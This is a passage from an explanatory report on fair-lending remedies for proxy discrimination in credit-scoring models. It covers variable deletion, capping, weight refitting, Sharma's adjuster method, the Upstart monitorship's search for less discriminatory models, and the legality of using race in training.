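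The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B and did not cover small lenders or state regulators. Interviewees said regulators' examinations drove their work more than lawsuits did, so some lenders may now be doing less of it.

### Deleting the variable

Deleting a flagged variable is simple and easy to explain to a regulator. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much the variable adds to the others. In Bartlett and colleagues' test on a European lender, deleting three variables lowered the AUC by only 0.0025. Sharma's test used Californian census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Deleting education lowered that model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887, which means it would rank about nine fewer pairs of people correctly out of every 1,000.

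Lam deleted variables from a national survey of mortgage borrowers if their correlation with being Black was above 0.05 or below −0.05. This removed 89 of 1,012 variables, and accuracy fell significantly. A cutoff that low would also remove the credit score in the earlier example, which had a correlation of 0.20 with race and predicted default equally well within each race.

Deleting a variable can also fail to remove the proxy effect, because other variables take over its role. In the second version of the prepaid phone example, having the phone raises the default rate by 4 points within each group, and the phone's total weight is 10 points. Suppose 20% of group A and 80% of group B also pay their rent in cash. Within each group, paying in cash is unrelated to having the phone or to defaulting.

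A linear model with both variables gives the phone a weight of 8.4 points and cash rent a weight of 4.4. If the lender deletes the phone, the weight on cash rent rises to 7.4 points, and the gap between the groups' average predicted risks narrows from 7.7 points to 4.5. This would count as progress in a drop-one analysis, but the lender has removed a variable with some real predictive value and now relies entirely on one that predicts risk only as a proxy.

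#### Gillis's case against policing inputs

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that lenders and regulators cannot control a machine-learning model's outcomes by controlling its inputs. One reason is that removing a forbidden variable usually leaves its information in the other inputs. Using mortgage applications from the Boston area, Gillis predicted applicants' marital status with an AUC of 0.90 and whether they were older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84. The inputs were mostly traditional mortgage variables, so the newer data some lenders use might reveal even more.

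Nobody has a complete model of why people default, so reviewers who want to delete variables that are useful only as proxies tend to rely on plausible stories about which ones those are. A regulator could instead approve a short list of inputs and ban the rest, but Gillis points out that the traditional variables on such a list can act as proxies too. The list might also exclude data, such as rent payments, that would help people with thin credit files.

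Excluding information can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis simulates a case in which equally able people from the majority and the minority are equally likely to default, but colleges discriminate against the minority. As an illustration with invented numbers, each group has 1,000 people, half of whom have high ability and default 5% of the time, while the other half default 15% of the time. Only people with high ability attend college, 400 from the majority and 200 from the minority.

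A model that uses only college attendance predicts a default risk of 5% for people who attended and 12.1% for everyone else. Its average predicted risk is 9.3% for the majority and 10.7% for the minority, although both groups default at a rate of 10%. A model that also uses each person's group can account for the discrimination. It predicts 13.3% for majority members who did not attend and 11.3% for minority members who did not, and the gap between the averages disappears.

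Gillis argues that it is hard to predict whether including the protected class will narrow the gap. *Big Data and Discrimination* reaches the same conclusion about loan prices. Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead, for example by running a lender's model on a set of applicants and comparing the prices it gives to similar borrowers.

Outcome tests would detect the cash-rent problem only if it produced a large enough gap. They also cannot show why a gap exists, and under the CFPB's 2026 rule a gap alone no longer violates the ECOA. Whatever the legal standard, a lender that deletes a variable has to refit and retest the whole model, because the weights on the other variables will change.

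### Capping or rescaling its values

A lender can sometimes remove the revealing values of a variable and keep the rest. Sharma gives the example of trimming the length of an applicant's credit history. If the lender records every history longer than 20 years as 20 years, a 40-year history no longer identifies an older applicant.

Upstart caps some of its time-related variables in this way. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the company's model, recommended capping more of the non-traditional ones. Capping reduces what a variable reveals, but it may not help the people it is meant to protect. In the Federal Reserve's data, long credit histories already earned too few points, and a cap would probably have lowered older borrowers' scores further.

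Upstart also rescales its data on colleges. According to Relman Colfax, the company groups colleges by their graduates' average income and treats what it calls minority-serving institutions, where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, separately. Suppose graduates of these institutions earn $50,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $60,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $55,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model would treat the college as if its graduates earned $66,000, which is 10% above the average for other colleges.

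This removes the average difference between the two kinds of college but keeps the ranking within each kind. It also assumes that none of the average difference should count, even if lower earnings make loans harder to repay. Someone who sees the earnings gap as a result of discrimination may accept that assumption, but repayment data cannot establish it.

### Refitting the weights

A more precise repair keeps the variable's own effect and removes only its proxy effect. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* attributes one such method to Pope and Sydnor (2011), who illustrated it with employment data. The lender fits the model with the protected class included as a variable, then scores every applicant using the average value of that variable.

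In the second version of the phone example, the model with the group included is

default = 0.10 + 0.04 × phone + 0.10 × group

where "group" is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The groups are the same size, so the average value is 0.5. Putting that into the formula for everyone gives

repaired risk = 0.15 + 0.04 × phone

The phone's weight falls from 10 points to 4, which is its own effect.

| Model | Risk without a prepaid phone | Risk with a prepaid phone |
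|---|---|---|
| Phone only | 12% | 22% |
| Phone deleted | 17% | 17% |
| Phone and group: group A | 10% | 14% |
| Phone and group: group B | 20% | 24% |
| Repaired | 15% | 19% |

The average predicted risk stays at 17%, the true rate for all borrowers. If the phone were a pure proxy, as in the first version of the example, the repair would set its weight to zero, which is the same as deleting it. If the proxy effect had hidden part of a real signal, the repair would increase the weight, which deletion cannot do. This happened with the age of accounts in the Federal Reserve's study.

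The repair makes the average prediction for each group less accurate. Group B's true default rate is 23.2%, but its average prediction falls from 20.0% in the phone-only model to 18.2% in the repaired model, which no longer uses the phone as a proxy for membership in group B. Group A's true rate is 10.8%, but its average prediction rises from 14.0% to 15.8%. A lender that sets prices by predicted risk would therefore undercharge group B and overcharge group A by more than before.

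The repair may not change any decisions either. A lender that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 18% would refuse all the phone users under either model. With a cutoff of 20%, it would refuse them under the phone-only model and accept everyone under the repaired one. In a model with many variables, the repair would mainly make the phone count for less relative to variables like missed payments.

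#### The same idea in machine-learning models

A decision tree can't meaningfully score an applicant as half a member of a group, so the lender can instead score each applicant once as a member of each group and average the results, weighted by the groups' sizes. Lam's simpler version trains the model with race and then scores everyone as white. In the survey of mortgage borrowers, this recovered most of the accuracy lost by deleting the 89 variables.

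Scoring everyone as white gives the right weights in the phone example, but it would put the average risk at 12% instead of 17%, so the lender would have to reset its cutoff. It could also lose information in a flexible model. If a variable predicted default only among Black borrowers, scoring everyone as white would ignore it.

Every version needs enough people from each group at each value of the variable. Lam's example is historically Black colleges, which too few white people attend for a model to separate the effect of the college from the effect of race. Lam would delete or replace only those values and keep the rest of the variable.

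Accurate class labels matter as much, because a repair based on the mislabelled borrowers in the earlier phone example would leave most of the proxy effect in place. Model-fitting methods that penalize large weights can also leave some of the effect, because they may give a proxy some weight even when the model includes the class itself.

### Adjusting the variable itself

Sharma's repair changes the variable before the lender's model receives it. A separate model, the adjuster, calculates a correction from the applicant's other variables and adds it to the flagged one:

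adjusted value = original value + correction

The lender trains the adjuster on people whose protected class it knows or has estimated. Training minimizes

M² + λ × (average squared correction)

where M is a smoothed version of the highest group share found at any value of the adjusted variable. The first term pushes the adjuster to break up concentrations of the group, and the second keeps the corrections small. The lender chooses λ, and a smaller λ allows larger corrections. Once the adjuster has finished training, it does not need anyone's protected class.

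Suppose that members of a group often have very low values of the variable. The other variables contain some clues about who belongs to the group, so the adjuster can use them to move likely members' values towards those more common among other people. Low values then no longer identify the group.

Sharma tested this adjustment on synthetic data with 20 other variables, two of which jointly carried information about the group. The highest group share fell by between 35% and 72%, and every variable that had failed the detection test passed it after adjustment. When a flagged variable was highly predictive, its adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the AUC that deletion would have lost. When it was only slightly predictive, the results ranged from 39% to 137%, but the AUC differences were so small that these percentages mean little.

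In the census test, the flagged variable was education, which the detection test had linked to the category "some other race alone". The table shows the results for an adjuster built from a neural network.

| Version of education | Highest group share | AUC gained over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Original plus random noise | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Lightly adjusted (λ = 0.2) | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
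| Moderately adjusted (λ = 0.05) | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Heavily adjusted (λ = 0.001) | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The three adjusted versions kept between 51% and 89% of the original variable's advantage over deletion, and all three fell below the 28% threshold. Adding random noise to the variable also weakened its link with race, but removed nearly all of its value.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because the lender's model still receives the other variables. If someone's original value is 10 and the adjuster adds 2, the model receives 12, along with everything the adjuster used to calculate the 2. A flexible enough model could therefore learn to subtract the 2 and recover the 10. Together, the adjusted variable and the others reveal exactly as much about race as before. Sharma says that the method deals only with single variables, not combinations, but the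 adjustment itself may turn a single-variable proxy into a combination of variables that acts as one.

The method also targets a variable's capacity to act as a proxy, regardless of why the variable predicts default. The adjuster never uses repayment data, so it cannot prioritize preserving a variable's own effect over its proxy effect. Two applicants with the same education can receive different adjusted values because the rest of their files suggest different races, and a lender might find that harder to defend than the original variable.

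### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap, rather than removing or repairing individual variables. The more thorough searches that Black and colleagues heard about involve thousands of candidate models. Analysts vary the inputs, how those inputs are constructed and the fitting settings, then choose the model with the smallest gap among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Picking the best of thousands favours models that did well partly by luck, so the lender should measure the chosen model's gap again on new applicants.

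Such a search does not test for proxies, so the model it selects may still contain one, and may leave out a variable that was a good measure of creditworthiness.

#### What the monitor of Upstart's model found

The fullest public account of a search comes from Relman Colfax's work as the monitor of Upstart's model between 2020 and 2024. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. It treated a ratio below 0.90 as a meaningful disparity if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if a lender approved 45% of Black applicants and 54% of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.83.

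The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, sex or age. But the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both 2021 and early 2022. The two findings are compatible, as the credit score example showed.

The monitor then searched for alternatives by varying the model's settings and combinations of variables. It would not recommend a model that performed meaningfully worse, created a large new gap for another protected class, significantly widened an existing gap or was much less accurate for some group. It found a model that would probably have been a viable alternative with a smaller gap for Black applicants. Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor never recommended adopting the alternative. It had not yet checked whether the alternative was less accurate for some groups.

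#### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its standard for deciding when an alternative model performs well enough. The monitor estimated a likely range for the existing model's performance and would accept any alternative that performed within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference in performance between the two models directly.

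For example, suppose the existing model scores 80 on a measure of accuracy, with a likely range of 78 to 82, and the alternative scores 79. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79 is within that range. But if both models are tested on the same loans, luck affects their scores in much the same way, so the 1-point difference might be uncertain by only 0.3 points. Upstart could then be confident that the alternative is less accurate.

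Upstart has the better method for detecting a drop in accuracy. The monitor's range is also an odd measure of how large a drop to tolerate, because a lender whose performance is harder to predict would have to accept a larger one. But the monitor is right that a real difference can be too small to matter. It found that a potential alternative was essentially indistinguishable from Upstart's model at predicting default alone. However, Upstart also predicts early repayment and says that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy.

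Upstart had also built its existing model to score as well as possible on the company's chosen measure, so almost any alternative would score slightly lower. The monitor warned that if a lender insists on no loss, even an elaborate search for alternatives could become "window-dressing". The two sides needed to agree on a limit to the loss, perhaps in dollars, because no statistical method could set one for them.

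Upstart has since developed a search based on adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for gaps between groups and the first model uses its feedback to reduce them. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use this method to narrow approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. In the example with a ratio of 0.83, it would normally use a more traditional search. The monitor did not check how well the new method works.

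### May a lender train a model on protected data?

Sharma's adjuster, adversarial debiasing and refitting the weights all use applicants' race or sex while the lender is building its model. Many lenders think this is illegal. Regulation B bars lenders from considering race "in any aspect of a credit transaction", and Lam concludes that the regulation may currently rule out the repair Lam proposes. The CFPB's 2026 comment, which refers to "advantaging" people, adds to the legal risk.

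Defenders of repair reply that the finished model does not use race as an input, so two applicants with identical files get identical scores whatever their race. The lender uses race only in training, to stop other variables from standing in for it, and defenders argue that this serves the purpose of the ban better than leaving the proxy effect in place. Black and colleagues reject the view that such methods amount to disparate treatment, though Sharma notes that the law remains unsettled.

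The objection would also apply to deleting a variable because it correlates with race, or to comparing thousands of finished models and picking the one with the smallest gap between groups. In both cases, the lender uses data on race to choose its model. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the firm's lawyers were comfortable with such a search because it used demographic data only to score the candidate models. If the search is lawful, it is hard to see why using the same data to correct a weight should be worse.

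The reply works best for refitted weights, because refitting does not target any particular approval rate and can lower a disadvantaged group's scores as well as raise them. Searching for the smallest gap between groups, or training a model to reduce that gap, is easier to describe as an attempt to advantage a group. A cautious lender could refit the weights only as a test and use the result to decide whether to keep or delete the variable.

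### When keeping the variable is defensible

The best reason to keep a variable is that it predicts default about equally well within each group, in a test with reliable labels and enough people. The credit score in the earlier example meets this standard. Relman Colfax applied similar reasoning to age. Some of Upstart's variables identified applicants aged 62 or over well, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the only or main reason they predicted repayment, so it did not treat them as close proxies.

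Many variables will be partly proxies. If the lender cannot refit the weights, it has to choose between the full weight and none. In the second phone example, the full weight is 10 points, of which 4 are the phone's own effect and 6 are the proxy effect. Keeping the variable overstates the phone's own effect by 6 points and deleting it understates that effect by 4, so deletion is closer. If the own effect were 7 points and the proxy effect 3, keeping the variable would be closer. Choosing the smaller error roughly matches the Federal Reserve's concern with variables that are "primarily" proxies. The lender also has to check the effects of the remaining variables after a deletion.

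The case for keeping a variable is weaker when the lender could use a more direct measure. In Northside, the lender should try data on savings and jobs before defending its use of district. If it still cannot tell whether savings or the closed employer explain the defaults, it has little basis for keeping district. Sometimes the rules decide whether a variable stays. For example, a lender has to count reliable alimony.

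One lender in the interviews often skipped statistical testing when a model used only ordinary credit data or the usual questions on an application form. Widespread use is poor evidence that a variable is harmless, since lenders once commonly discounted working women's wages.
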